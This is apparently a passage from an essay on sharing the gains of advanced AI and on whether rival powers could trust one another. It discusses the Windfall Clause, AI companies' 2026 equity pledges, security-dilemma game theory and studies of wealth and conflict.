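The value of the first 0.1% of output to a recipient depends on their utility function. World output in 2017 was about $11,000 per person. Suppose it grows a thousandfold while the population stays the same, and consider someone who still lives on $1,000 a year. If those in control share out 0.1% of output equally, this person's income rises to $12,000. Sharing out 1% raises it to $111,000, and sharing out 10% raises it to $1.1 million.

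With logarithmic utility, going from no share to 0.1% is worth 3.6 doublings and going from 1% to 10% is worth 3.3, so the two steps matter about equally. If γ is 2, the first step is worth over a hundred times as much as the second. With logarithmic utility and millionfold growth, the first step is worth 13.4 doublings and the second is still worth 3.3. To someone with linear values, the second step is worth ninety times as much as the first at any level of growth, because it adds ninety times as much to the share.

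The same reasoning applies to those who give. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people who want cheap meat, and slightly about farm animals. Once the world is rich enough, this planner will act against factory farming because the cost has become trivial, whereas a planner who cared nothing for animals would never do so, however rich the world became. Reducing the chance that nobody cares at all therefore matters more, when wealth is very great, than raising average generosity.

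Having several powers with different values would reduce that chance. If each of ten powers independently had a 30% chance of funding some cheap but unpopular cause, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of them would fund it. With a single world ruler, funding would depend on that ruler's own generosity. This advantage disappears if another power hates the cause enough to stop it, and Bostrom and colleagues exclude values with direct opponents from their proposal.

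### The common good principle and the Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a common good principle for the early period. According to *Superintelligence 28*, it holds that people should develop superintelligence only if it is meant to benefit everyone, and should be guided by "widely shared ethical ideals". Bostrom thought collaboration should start early, while nobody knew who would benefit most from it, but saw that few people would yet consider the matter important enough for a detailed treaty. A broad principle is easier to sign, but it is also easy to evade because it doesn't specify how much anyone owes.

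The Windfall Clause is a contract in which an AI company promises, well in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits. *Windfall Clause*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the original idea to Bostrom too. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) developed it into a contract in *The Windfall Clause*, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) followed with a full report under the same title. The clause gives figures for the company's obligation, which depends on its profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, and is calculated in bands, like income tax.

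| Annual profit as a share of world output | Part of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.3 trillion. That comes to $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Even a company whose profits equalled half of world output would keep 56% of them.

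Signing early costs a company little because such profits are unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that, in 2019, has a 1% chance of earning them by 2060 and would then owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost of signing in 2019 at $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. By the same method, if the company waited until it was earning the profits, signing would cost about $4.9 trillion, or roughly 7,500 times as much.

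The low expected cost also makes the Clause easier to justify legally. American courts allow directors to make donations that they reasonably think will benefit the company, and judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company had recently been valued at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been an absurd salary for a small start-up to promise.

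Some people would prefer that governments tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, but point out that a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. They hope this would make countries' competition for the benefits of AI less hostile. But the company's own government could still tax the profits first. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing a company from its obligations if tax and the Clause together became too heavy, so a foreign country's share would depend on politics in the leading company's home country.

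The money would also need a recipient. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a proposed body that would hold it for all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the minimum for everyone.

### What companies and governments have promised

As of December 2026, no leading AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. The closest equivalent comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which in October committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may choose to add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value" over a starting level.

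Anthropic had made the first transfer by the time it listed on the stock market in November. It was about 847 million non-voting shares, worth roughly $70 billion at the offer price, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出* (2026), a Japanese news report on the final prospectus. The board will decide on each later contribution separately. If the share price rose tenfold and stayed there, it would pass five of the thresholds, and the fund could then receive anything from no more shares to another 10% of the company.

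The transfer is real, but it gives any particular recipient only a weak promise. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic. The company's board decides what it pays out for now, and four managers, three of them co-founders, will decide later. Anthropic says only that it "might explore" large gifts to nonprofits or payments to specific populations. In October, before the transfer, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action. His complaint that its wider goals were unspecified still applies.

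Anthropic says roughly 20% of its stock will serve the public, but this includes its co-founders' pledges to give away 80% of their holdings. The prospectus describes those pledges as revocable and not legally binding, 日本時事新聞 reports. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's public purpose as developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The company has a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people it affects, but the duty does not commit it to any particular sum of money.

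OpenAI once had something closer to a Windfall Clause. From 2019 it capped what investors could earn, and everything above the cap was to go to its nonprofit parent. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the whole board under an agreement with California's attorney general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained. The most important, in its view, is a duty to put the company's mission first in safety and security decisions, which concerns control more than money. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to causes such as health research, according to Fortune (2026), but that sum is fixed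 and would not grow with a windfall.

Other plans would share the gains within one country. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to American sovereign funds, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). In June, President Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). Elon Musk has promised a SpaceX share to every child in America, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

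None of these plans would give China or India a claim on American gains, and no government appears to have made a binding promise to share its gains with a rival. A national fund might even intensify the rivalry, because it would give voters a direct financial interest in their own country's companies winning.

### Settling early and wanting more later

People who bargain before anyone knows who will lead may also not know what they will want. In the Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people with very different values agree today partly because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of these, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and their aims will diverge. For example, one person may seek unbroken bliss, while another wants a life of projects and ambitions.

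Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. People who start from the same spot and walk ten metres are still close together whichever way they go, but after a hundred miles even slight differences in direction leave them far apart. On this view, present agreement is weak evidence that the parties to an early bargain would still accept it after long reflection.

In the insurance example, a party with logarithmic utility and an even chance of leading would gladly give up that chance for a guaranteed 150 of the 1,000 units. If it later grew rich and came to value resources linearly, it would judge that the chance had been worth 500 units, more than three times what it accepted.

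This makes early bargains both easier to reach and more likely to cause resentment. They also create a problem for the long reflection, because the parties would irreversibly divide the universe before they had done much thinking. Leaving the uses of each share open would help, but the parties would have to fix the shares themselves, because otherwise whoever came out ahead would ask to renegotiate.

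### Whether the leader would still pay

Once a power knows that it has won, it no longer needs insurance against losing, and anything it shares is a loss. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* expected that everyone would support the common good principle until somebody gained an advantage, and that this party would then keep the gains.

If a leader that breaks the agreement risks retaliation that would leave it with only 10 units, the risk needed to make it keep its promise depends on its utility and on how much it has promised. With logarithmic utility, a 15% risk is enough to make it honour an equal split, and 2.3% is enough if it has promised the other side only 100 units. With linear utility, the figures are 50% and 10%. A modest promise is therefore much easier to enforce, and it still provides most of the insurance that a party with logarithmic utility wants. But insurance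 that makes losing comfortable also weakens the deterrent against a grab.

If the leader is a company, courts can supply the threat as long as the state remains stronger than the company. Handing over shares in advance to an owner the company doesn't control would be safer still, because the company would then have to take the shares back to break the agreement, instead of just failing to pay.

No court can force a state to hand over what it promised, and a government can confiscate foreign-owned shares in its own companies. While neither was ahead, two rivals could instead each place some of their data centres and power stations on the other's territory, so that whichever fell behind would already hold part of what it was owed. The leader would then have to seize those facilities by force, and whether it tried would depend on how well the other state could defend them.

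## Not knowing whether a rival will be content with its share

Two powers could each be content with half of everything and still fight over it, because neither can tell what the other wants. A power that suspects its rival is expansionist may try to take everything first, just to avoid being shut out.

### Arming out of fear

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes it this way: many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the people inside without threatening the neighbors. But Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies.

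In the spiral model, a frightened state arms, its neighbour takes the new weapons as a sign of greed and arms too, and the first state concludes it was right to be afraid. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, credit John Herz and the historian Herbert Butterfield with pioneering this idea around 1950. Each government knows its own aims are peaceful and assumes its rival knows it too, so the rival's objections look like proof of bad intentions. Jervis gives an example from the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, suggested reminding any nation that felt threatened by the treaty that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

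Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two perfectly rational players could fall into the same trap. His example is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because the householder might shoot, or because the householder might think the burglar is about to shoot, and so on.

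In the deterrence model, by contrast, the rival is greedy, and reassuring it invites an attack. According to a course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, war in both models results from false expectations about what will make the other side comply, but the mistakes are opposite. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s had learned the lesson of the spiral model too well. They treated Hitler as the leader of an insecure country with limited grievances, and their policy would have suited such a country. A government that sees its rival building a fleet of spacecraft has the same difficulty, since either fear or greed could explain the fleet.

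### How sure a power has to be

Suppose two powers must each decide whether to hold back or grab, without seeing what the other does. Let R be the value to a power if both hold back, T its value if it grabs alone, P its value if both grab, and S its value if only the rival grabs. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth qR + (1 − q)S on average, and grabbing is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is at least as good when

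q ≥ (P − S) ÷ [(R − T) + (P − S)]

The formula applies to powers for which R is greater than T. A power that prefers grabbing alone to mutual restraint, and prefers a fight to being shut out, will grab no matter how much it trusts its rival.

| Situation | R | T | P | S | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little to gain from restraint | 10 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| A lone grab becomes less tempting | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 43% |
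| Being shut out also becomes worse | 10 | 6 | 3 | −7 | 71% |

Drexler's argument is mostly about the fall from 75% to 43%. Once a fair share provides nearly everything a power wants, it has little reason to take the rest. But a larger future also gives it more to lose if its rival takes everything, and in the table this almost cancels the improvement.

The earlier example of two equal powers with logarithmic utility shows roughly how far abundance can help. Suppose the winner of a fight gets the whole future total, and the loser keeps only what it has today. If both powers grab, each has an even chance of winning, but if only one does, surprise improves its chances.

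| Chance that a lone grab succeeds | 10-fold growth | 1,000-fold growth | Billionfold growth | Limit for unlimited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 24% | 21% | 20% |
| 80% | No trust is enough | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 90% | No trust is enough | 98% | 86% | 80% |

Growth lowers the trust a power needs in order to hold back, but only up to a point. If a surprise grab has an 80% chance of working, a power must be at least 60% sure that its rival will be content with its share, even if the total is infinite. Reducing that 80% to 60% lowers the trust needed far more than increasing growth from a thousandfold to a billionfold. A power with linear values would grab in every case in the table.

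According to Jervis, fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could be fairly relaxed about trouble on the Continent, while Austria had strong neighbours on every side and claimed a right to interfere in their domestic politics.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky show how much moving in turn can help. In the case that required 75% trust, a power that moves first and is observed by its rival needs to be only 30% sure that the rival is an ordinary state that would return its restraint. The first mover expects the rival to answer a grab with a grab, so it can no longer hope to grab alone. T therefore drops out of the calculation, and the threshold becomes (P − S) ÷ (R − S). If the rival has a 10% chance of mistaking restraint for a grab, the threshold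 rises only to 33%, but those mistakes cause one in ten peaceful openings to start a fight.

Trust also has to be mutual. Suppose everybody knows that one power is satisfied with its share, but that power thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival is too. If they must move at the same time, and holding back makes sense only when that chance is at least 75%, the first power will grab. The rival can work this out and will grab as well, even if it is satisfied. A power gains nothing here by proving its own contentment unless its rival can do the same.

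A guarantee for anyone who is shut out could lower the trust needed to hold back. Jervis discusses a proposal to promise white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. The promise might have encouraged them to stay, because nobody would have needed to leave before the others did. Among rival powers, a guarantee that raised S from −7 to 0 would lower the trust needed from 71% to 43%. But if it also softened the consequences of a failed grab and so raised T from 6 to 9, the trust needed would rise to 75%. A guarantee that protects only the victims of a grab is therefore much better for peace than one that also protects failed aggressors.

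### How a small doubt can spread

Even a very small chance of facing a committed aggressor can start an arms race. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyse two governments that decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each government knows its own cost of building but not the other's. If neither builds, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets a small gain and the other suffers a loss larger than any government's cost of building.

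Suppose the loss is 10, the gain is 0.08, and a government's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A government with a cost below 0.08 will build even if it is certain that its rival won't. Only 1% of possible governments are like this, and the other 99% would prefer that nobody built. If a government thinks its rival will build with probability p, it will build too when

cost ≤ 0.08 × (1 − p) + 10 × p

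With a 1% chance that the rival builds, the right side is about 0.18, so every government with a cost below that, or 2.2% of possible governments, will arm in self-defence. Each side can work this out, and a 2.2% risk is enough to make 3.8% arm. After five steps of this reasoning 11% arm, after ten 40% do, and after fourteen everyone does. Because these steps happen in the governments' reasoning, the arms race can begin before any aggressor has appeared.

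Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition. For every possible cost c, the share of governments with costs of c or less, multiplied by the loss from being left unarmed, must be at least c. An even spread of costs always meets the condition. If most governments have high costs, the fear can stop spreading. For instance, if the share with costs below c is (c ÷ 8)² and the gain from building alone is 0.8, 1% of governments are again committed aggressors, and the fear spreads no further than about 1.3% of governments. A race could still start if every government expected one.

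Abundance could restart the chain reaction. If the loss from being left behind were 100 instead of 10, because the future at stake was larger, the same 1% would lead 5% to arm, then 52%, then everyone. Cheaper weapons would have a similar effect. So a lower temptation to grab does not guarantee a calmer world, because a few grabbers are enough to frighten the rest, who now have more to lose.

Baliga and Sjöström find that the contagion requires doubt on both sides. If everyone knew that one government's cost was, say, 4, it would have no reason to arm against a 1% risk, and its rival would know that. When committed aggressors are rare, a single power could therefore prevent a panic by being open about its cost. Openness could not reassure a power that had good reason to think its rival was a committed aggressor.

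### When talk can help

Talk looks useless here because every government wants its rival to disarm, whatever it plans to do itself, so a promise with nothing to back it should convince nobody. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that the obvious scheme fails, because an arms race would be certain if all the tougher governments announced that they were hawks and all the gentler ones that they were doves.

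A less obvious arrangement works, in which the gentlest governments truthfully call themselves doves and the toughest falsely do the same. Only those in between, which would match whatever they expected their rival to do, call themselves hawks. If both governments say they are hawks, both hold back. If one says hawk and the other says dove, both arm. If both say they are doves, the sincere ones hold back and the liars arm.

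Moderately tough governments have a reason to be honest, because they care most about knowing what their rival will do. By calling themselves hawks, they get into more arms races but avoid unpleasant surprises. Their honesty helps the others by stopping fear from spreading. Very aggressive governments frighten moderately tough ones, which in turn frighten gentle ones. Once the moderately tough have identified themselves, a gentle government whose rival calls itself a dove has less to worry about.

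In the example with evenly spread costs, about 80% of governments would be sincere doves, 14% insincere doves and 6% hawks. Neither side would arm in 65% of encounters, compared with none if they could not talk. In another 22%, one side would arm alone against a trusting rival, and in the remaining 13% both would arm. If the gain from arming alone were a tenth as large, neither side would arm in 86% of encounters.

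Baliga and Sjöström show that some betrayal of this kind is unavoidable, because committed aggressors would never agree to reveal themselves. They also warn that talk cannot prevent an attack if striking first has a large advantage. Talks between rivals might therefore slow the building of rockets or data centres, but they would protect rivals much less if whoever moved first could seize the solar system for good.

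### Signals that an expansionist would not send

If words are unconvincing because they are easy to fake, a satisfied power could do something that an expansionist would lose too much by copying. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

Kydd (2007, first published 2005), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, develops this into a game with two rounds. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a version with simple payoffs. A satisfied power gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival, 0 if neither cooperates, and −1 if its rival exploits it. For an expansionist, the first two payoffs are swapped, so it gets 2 for exploiting its rival and 1 for mutual cooperation. The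 first round is a test in which every payoff is multiplied by α, and the second is played for full stakes.

Let t be the chance that the rival is satisfied. An expansionist that pretends to be satisfied in the test gives up α. In return, it has a chance t of meeting a trusting rival and gaining 2 in the second round, so pretending doesn't pay if α is at least 2t. A satisfied power that cooperates in the test loses α(1 − 2t) on average when t is below one half, and it can expect to gain 2t later. The test therefore tells the two kinds of power apart when

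2t ≤ α ≤ 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

| Initial trust | Smallest test that works | Largest test that works |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.00% of the later stakes | 2.04% |
| 10% | 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 67% | 200% |

Kydd concludes that two satisfied states can always find a suitable test, however little they trust each other at first. The formula supports this, but it also implies that very distrustful states would have to set the test precisely. At 1% trust, satisfied powers would refuse a test that is 3% too large, and expansionists would pass one that is slightly too small.

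The prospect of abundance makes such tests less informative, because the more there is to win later, the more an expansionist gains by looking harmless now. Suppose a power gives up the equivalent of everything it owns today, while the future prize is a thousand times larger. In Kydd's terms, α is 0.001, so an expansionist with linear values would make the sacrifice unless its rival's trust was already below 1 in 2,000.

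The powers could get around this by expanding in stages, with no stage much larger than the one before. Jervis recommends breaking a large transaction into smaller ones, so that each side can check on the other and loses little if the other cheats. Stages would make trust easier to build, but they would also weaken the main reason to hold back. Drexler's case for restraint requires the powers to treat the whole expansion as one decision, since a power that looks only one doubling ahead has much less to lose from a grab.

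Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. As predicted, satisfied pairs cooperated most in the second round when the stakes of the first were moderate. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round were satisfied types, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. But cooperation was much rarer overall than the theory predicts. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a satisfied partner, satisfied pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at moderate stakes. Governments have more time and better advice than students, but also more to lose.

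Scholars also disagree about how often satisfied states fight by mistake. Kydd argues that most mistrust in the Cold War was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy, and that tragic spirals between satisfied states are probably a small proportion of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not be true when states meet repeatedly. If a state doesn't know when its rival has misread its actions, it may take the rival's reaction for unprovoked aggression, and a single mistake can lead to permanent conflict. The chance of such a conflict can be substantial even when mistakes are extremely rare.

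If each side can see what the other has perceived, however, two ordinary states eventually learn to cooperate. A shared public record of launches and construction in space would therefore be useful even if it revealed nothing about anyone's motives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suspect that misperceptions are more likely in covert and cyber operations, and much of the competition over AI would take place through such operations.

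### What could show that a power is satisfied

A sign that a rival is satisfied is less convincing the more often expansionists would copy it. Suppose a power thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is satisfied, and every satisfied rival would give a certain sign. If half of all expansionists would give it too, seeing the sign raises the chance to 67%. For the chance to reach 75%, no more than one expansionist in three could give the sign. If the power started at 20%, the limit would be one in twelve. A satisfied rival might still try to take more out of fear, so the chance that it holds back is lower than the chance that it is satisfied.

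Leaving reachable resources untouched would be the most natural sign that a power is content with its share, but in distant space an expansionist could do the same and lose almost nothing. A century's delay adds about one part in a hundred million to a journey of 10 billion light years. If an agreement keeps everyone else away too, an expansionist can wait without losing its place. Hanson's model even gives some ambitious colonists a reason to stay at home while their economies are growing quickly. This restraint, which the long reflection needs most, is therefore very weak evidence of what a power wants.

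Leaving nearby resources alone would be more informative. A power would give up a real advantage if it chose not to seize most of the Sun's energy when it had good reason to think nobody could stop it. But few powers would ever be able to show such restraint, and by the time one could, its rivals might be too weak for their trust to matter.

A power could also limit its capacity by building fewer rockets, robot factories or AI chips than it could. An expansionist would give up more by doing this than a satisfied power would, because it would have used the extra capacity. But very fast growth would make the limit easy to reverse. If factories could copy themselves every month, a power that had kept only a thousandth of its capacity could rebuild the rest in ten months. Hitler accepted a limit in the 1935 naval accord, which held the German fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's. Baliga and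 Sjöström use the accord as an example of an insincere dove's strategy.

Limits on weapons can also make a surprise attack more tempting. Schelling (1980), in *The strategy of conflict*, points out that the danger of surprise attack can reverse the usual case for having fewer missiles. Suppose each missile fired has a 90% chance of destroying one of the enemy's. If both sides have 1,000, the side attacked first has about 100 left to retaliate with. If both have 20, it has only about two. A satisfied power may therefore refuse a strict limit for its safety, and its refusal would not prove that it was greedy.

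A third possibility is to let rivals inspect the AI systems that run a power's economy and armed forces. If an AI had a goal without any natural limit, inspectors might find it, and an expansionist could not easily explain it away. But the expansionist could show inspectors a harmless system and keep a different one elsewhere. Inspectors would also need methods good enough to detect a backdoor, which Shulman thinks will be hard in the early years. Even a completely honest inspection would reveal little about what a government meant to tell its AI to do next. Inspection could also expose weaknesses that a rival could attack, so the power with the most to fear might be the least willing to allow it.

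How a power spends its income may be better evidence. The expansionist in the earlier example saved 80% of its income, while its neighbours saved only 16%. If it had copied their spending for 30 years to appear content, it would have ended up with about a tenth of the wealth it could have had. Rivals could also check spending without access to secret weapons. An expansionist might pass off some investment as consumption, though, and a satisfied power might save heavily because it did not trust its neighbours. High consumption over many years would therefore suggest contentment more strongly than high saving would suggest greed.

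### Why contentment may not last

None of these signs can show what a power will want later. Jervis points out that leaders who favour the status quo cannot bind their successors, and that even perfect inspection cannot rule out aggressive intentions in future. Inspection can only relieve immediate worries and give some warning.

This is a serious limit for the long reflection. Suppose a power is certainly satisfied today but has a 1% chance each year of becoming permanently expansionist. The chance that it is still satisfied falls below 75% after 29 years and to 37% after a century. If the yearly risk were 0.1%, the chance would stay above 75% for about 287 years. To keep it above 75% for 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be below about 1 in 35,000, and no state has a record that could support such confidence.

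Growing richer can make a rival that was content with its share want more. Someone with many wants, only one of which has no diminishing returns, may spend almost everything on that one once rich. Careful thought can also change what a rival wants. If it goes well, people will give up some of the values they started with, and a government that now wants a comfortable life for its citizens might conclude that it ought to fill galaxies with happy minds. Its rivals would have reason to fear what it might later decide to want, even if they fully believed what it said about its present aims.

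A power could remove the doubt by making its values permanent, for example by handing its armed forces to an AI that would never allow expansion. But that would be irreversible. A single permanent rule against taking more than a certain share might be enough, and would leave every other question open. Rivals would still need a way to check that the rule was real and that nobody could remove it.

### Whether defence could take the place of trust

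Secure defences would reduce the need to know what a rival wants. Suppose such defences raised the value of being the only one to hold back from −7 to 2, and lowered the value of grabbing alone from 6 to 4. The trust needed in the earlier case would then fall from 71% to 14%. A power could also protect itself against a greedy rival without alarming a frightened one.

Drexler claims in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that such defences are possible even between very unequal powers, but this claim still needs an argument. We can test it with the contest formula used for civil wars. Suppose two powers arm in proportion to their wealth, and each unit of the defender's weapons counts for as much as e units of the attacker's. The table shows how large e must be for an attack to have a 90% chance of failing, where m measures how decisive an advantage in weapons is.

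| Attacker's wealth compared with defender's | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 3 |
| 9 times | 81 | 27 |
| 1,000 times | 9,000 | 3,000 |

The advantage defence needs rises in step with the inequality. A poorer power could partly compensate by spending a larger fraction of its wealth on defence, but it can't spend more than it has. On this formula, Drexler's claim is plausible for moderate inequality but doubtful for the extreme inequality an expansionist might reach. It could still be true if some defences don't weaken as the attacker spends more. A good cipher, for instance, can resist an opponent with a million times as many computers, although nobody can guarantee that it has no undiscovered weakness.

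Inequality does less to weaken the threat of retaliation. A richer power that wants only more resources gains nothing, even from a guaranteed victory, if the war destroys as much of its property as it captures. To deter it, the poorer power therefore needs to be able to destroy only as much as it owns itself, whether its rival is twice or a thousand times as rich. The poorer power must keep that ability after a surprise attack, and its rival must care about the loss. The threat would not deter an attacker that wanted dominance for its own sake.

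Weapons of retaliation are frightening, however, because a rival cannot be sure that their owner will use them only in reply. Jervis argues that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and also when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Retaliation may discourage attacks without meeting the second condition. Drexler's "genuinely defensive systems" would have to meet both, and many of the machines that advanced AI could produce might not. A robot factory that makes shields one month can make missiles the next. Inspectors can check what a machine can do more easily than what a government wants. If each power could prove that its systems could only defend, all of them could build as many as they liked without frightening one another.

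Even with perfect defences at home, a power could still fear losing every unclaimed asteroid and star to a rival that gets there first. In the trust formula, the loss from being shut out would therefore remain high. To defend a claim to a distant star system, a power might have to send machines there before its rivals do, but the long reflection asks everyone to delay such settlement. The powers could instead jointly guard the routes out of the solar system and stop any launch they had not agreed on. They would then need to trust one another only to keep watch, but each would have to accept that the others could stop its own ships.

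## What past conflicts and the present AI race show

If wealth makes powers cautious, past conflicts should show some sign of it. States and armed groups have often grown richer or poorer, and researchers have measured whether they then fought more or less. The AI race is a more direct test, because several of the people leading it say they expect AI to bring enormous abundance.

### Do rich states fight less?

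Wealthy countries rarely go to war with each other, but most of them are also democracies, so it is hard to tell whether their economies or their politics keep the peace. In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that their economies do. He estimated how likely pairs of states were to have a militarised dispute, which can range from a threat of force to full war, in any given year between 1950 and 1992. Pairs of democracies looked more peaceful than other pairs, but the effect of democracy disappeared once he accounted for economic development, openness to foreign capital, and whether the two states had similar interests.

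Gartzke argues that a modern economy runs on skills and finance, which an invader can't easily seize, so a rich state usually does better to buy what it wants than to conquer it. Open capital markets also make threats more believable, because investors leave when a crisis looks serious, and a leader who accepts that loss shows resolve without fighting. Richer states fought less with their neighbours, with whom disputes are often over territory, but their wealth also let them send forces farther away and fight distant states over how those states behaved.

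This evidence only partly supports the argument from abundance, because it suggests that rich powers lose interest in taking land but not in telling other countries how to live.

Even that part is in doubt. Dafoe (2011), in *Statistical Critiques of the Democratic Peace*, found that Gartzke's result depended on leaving certain communist countries and every year before 1966 out of the sample, on the controls for region, and on a faulty adjustment for changes over time. Dafoe concludes that the peace between democracies is still one of the most robust findings in the field. *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* later tested whether financial openness was connected closely enough with both democracy and peace to explain the link between them. Financial openness passed that test only for disputes in the 1980s, and only with one of two ways of coding democracy.

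If Dafoe is right, the long peace among rich countries is weak evidence that abundance makes rivals hold back. It would also give little reason to expect restraint when the main rivals are a democracy and a one-party state, since making both richer would not make both democratic.

### When incomes suddenly fall

Civil wars give researchers many more cases than wars between great powers. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, studied 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. Because war ruins economies, a simple comparison can't show whether hardship also causes war. The researchers therefore used rainfall, since dry years lower incomes where farmers depend on rain, and war doesn't cause dry years.

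They found that when growth dropped by five percentage points, the chance of a civil conflict in the following year rose by about 12 points, nearly half the average of 27%. They think slumps make it easier for militias to recruit young men who have no better work. Weak armies and bad roads make it hard for poor governments to stop the militias.

Economic slumps raised the risk of conflict about as much in the sample's richer countries as in its poorer ones. We would expect this if wealth raises both what a side can gain by fighting and what it can lose, though Miguel and colleagues call the result surprising.

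Later work has cast doubt on the link between slumps and conflict. Ciccone (2011), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, pointed out that rainfall tends to return to normal, so an ordinary year after a very wet one counts as a sharp fall even if the harvest is fine. When he looked at the amount of rain instead of the change, he found no sign that dry years led to conflict. The original result came from extra conflict two years after *wet* years, which is hard to explain by hunger or unemployment. In data that ran to 2009, he found no robust link between rain and conflict.

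Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that the question was about income, not rain. When they used the amount of rain to predict growth, and growth to predict conflict, the result held, though it fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also found that rain no longer predicted African growth after 1999, perhaps because other industries had grown, so the newer data could not test their claim.

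The estimate for a five-point slump calls for caution because it is scaled up from much smaller movements. In the study's own figures, a typical change in rainfall moved growth by only about one percentage point. The countrywide evidence seems too fragile to rely on heavily by itself. Both sides of the dispute recommended studying smaller areas, where researchers can see who lost income and who took up arms.

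### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Dube and Vargas (2013), in *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, did this for Colombia, where left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government had been fighting for decades. Colombia exports both coffee and oil, at prices largely set by world markets. Coffee takes a lot of labour to grow, while an oil field needs expensive equipment and few workers. For each commodity, the researchers compared municipalities that produced a lot with those that produced little, tracking attacks in more than 900 municipalities from 1988 to 2005.

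The two commodities had opposite effects. The numbers here are from Dube and Vargas's 2009 draft.

| Price change | Effect in the average affected municipality, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Coffee falls 68%, 1997 to 2003 | 4% more guerrilla attacks, 7% more paramilitary attacks, 8% more clashes, 6% more casualties |
| Oil rises 137%, 1998 to 2005 | 13% more paramilitary attacks where companies produce oil, 27% more where pipelines carry it |

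Rural wages fell when coffee prices did, and fighters became cheaper to recruit. Higher oil prices brought local governments more royalties, and armed groups went after the money. The mayors of six oil towns gave one paramilitary group control of over half their budgets. Thieves also drilled a great many holes in the main pipeline.

Dube and Vargas tested several other explanations. Satellite images showed no shift from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine, in the coffee regions. The government does not appear to have stopped enforcing the law, since its own attacks increased in both cases. The pattern also held for other products. Higher prices for sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco were associated with less violence, and higher prices for coal and gold with more.

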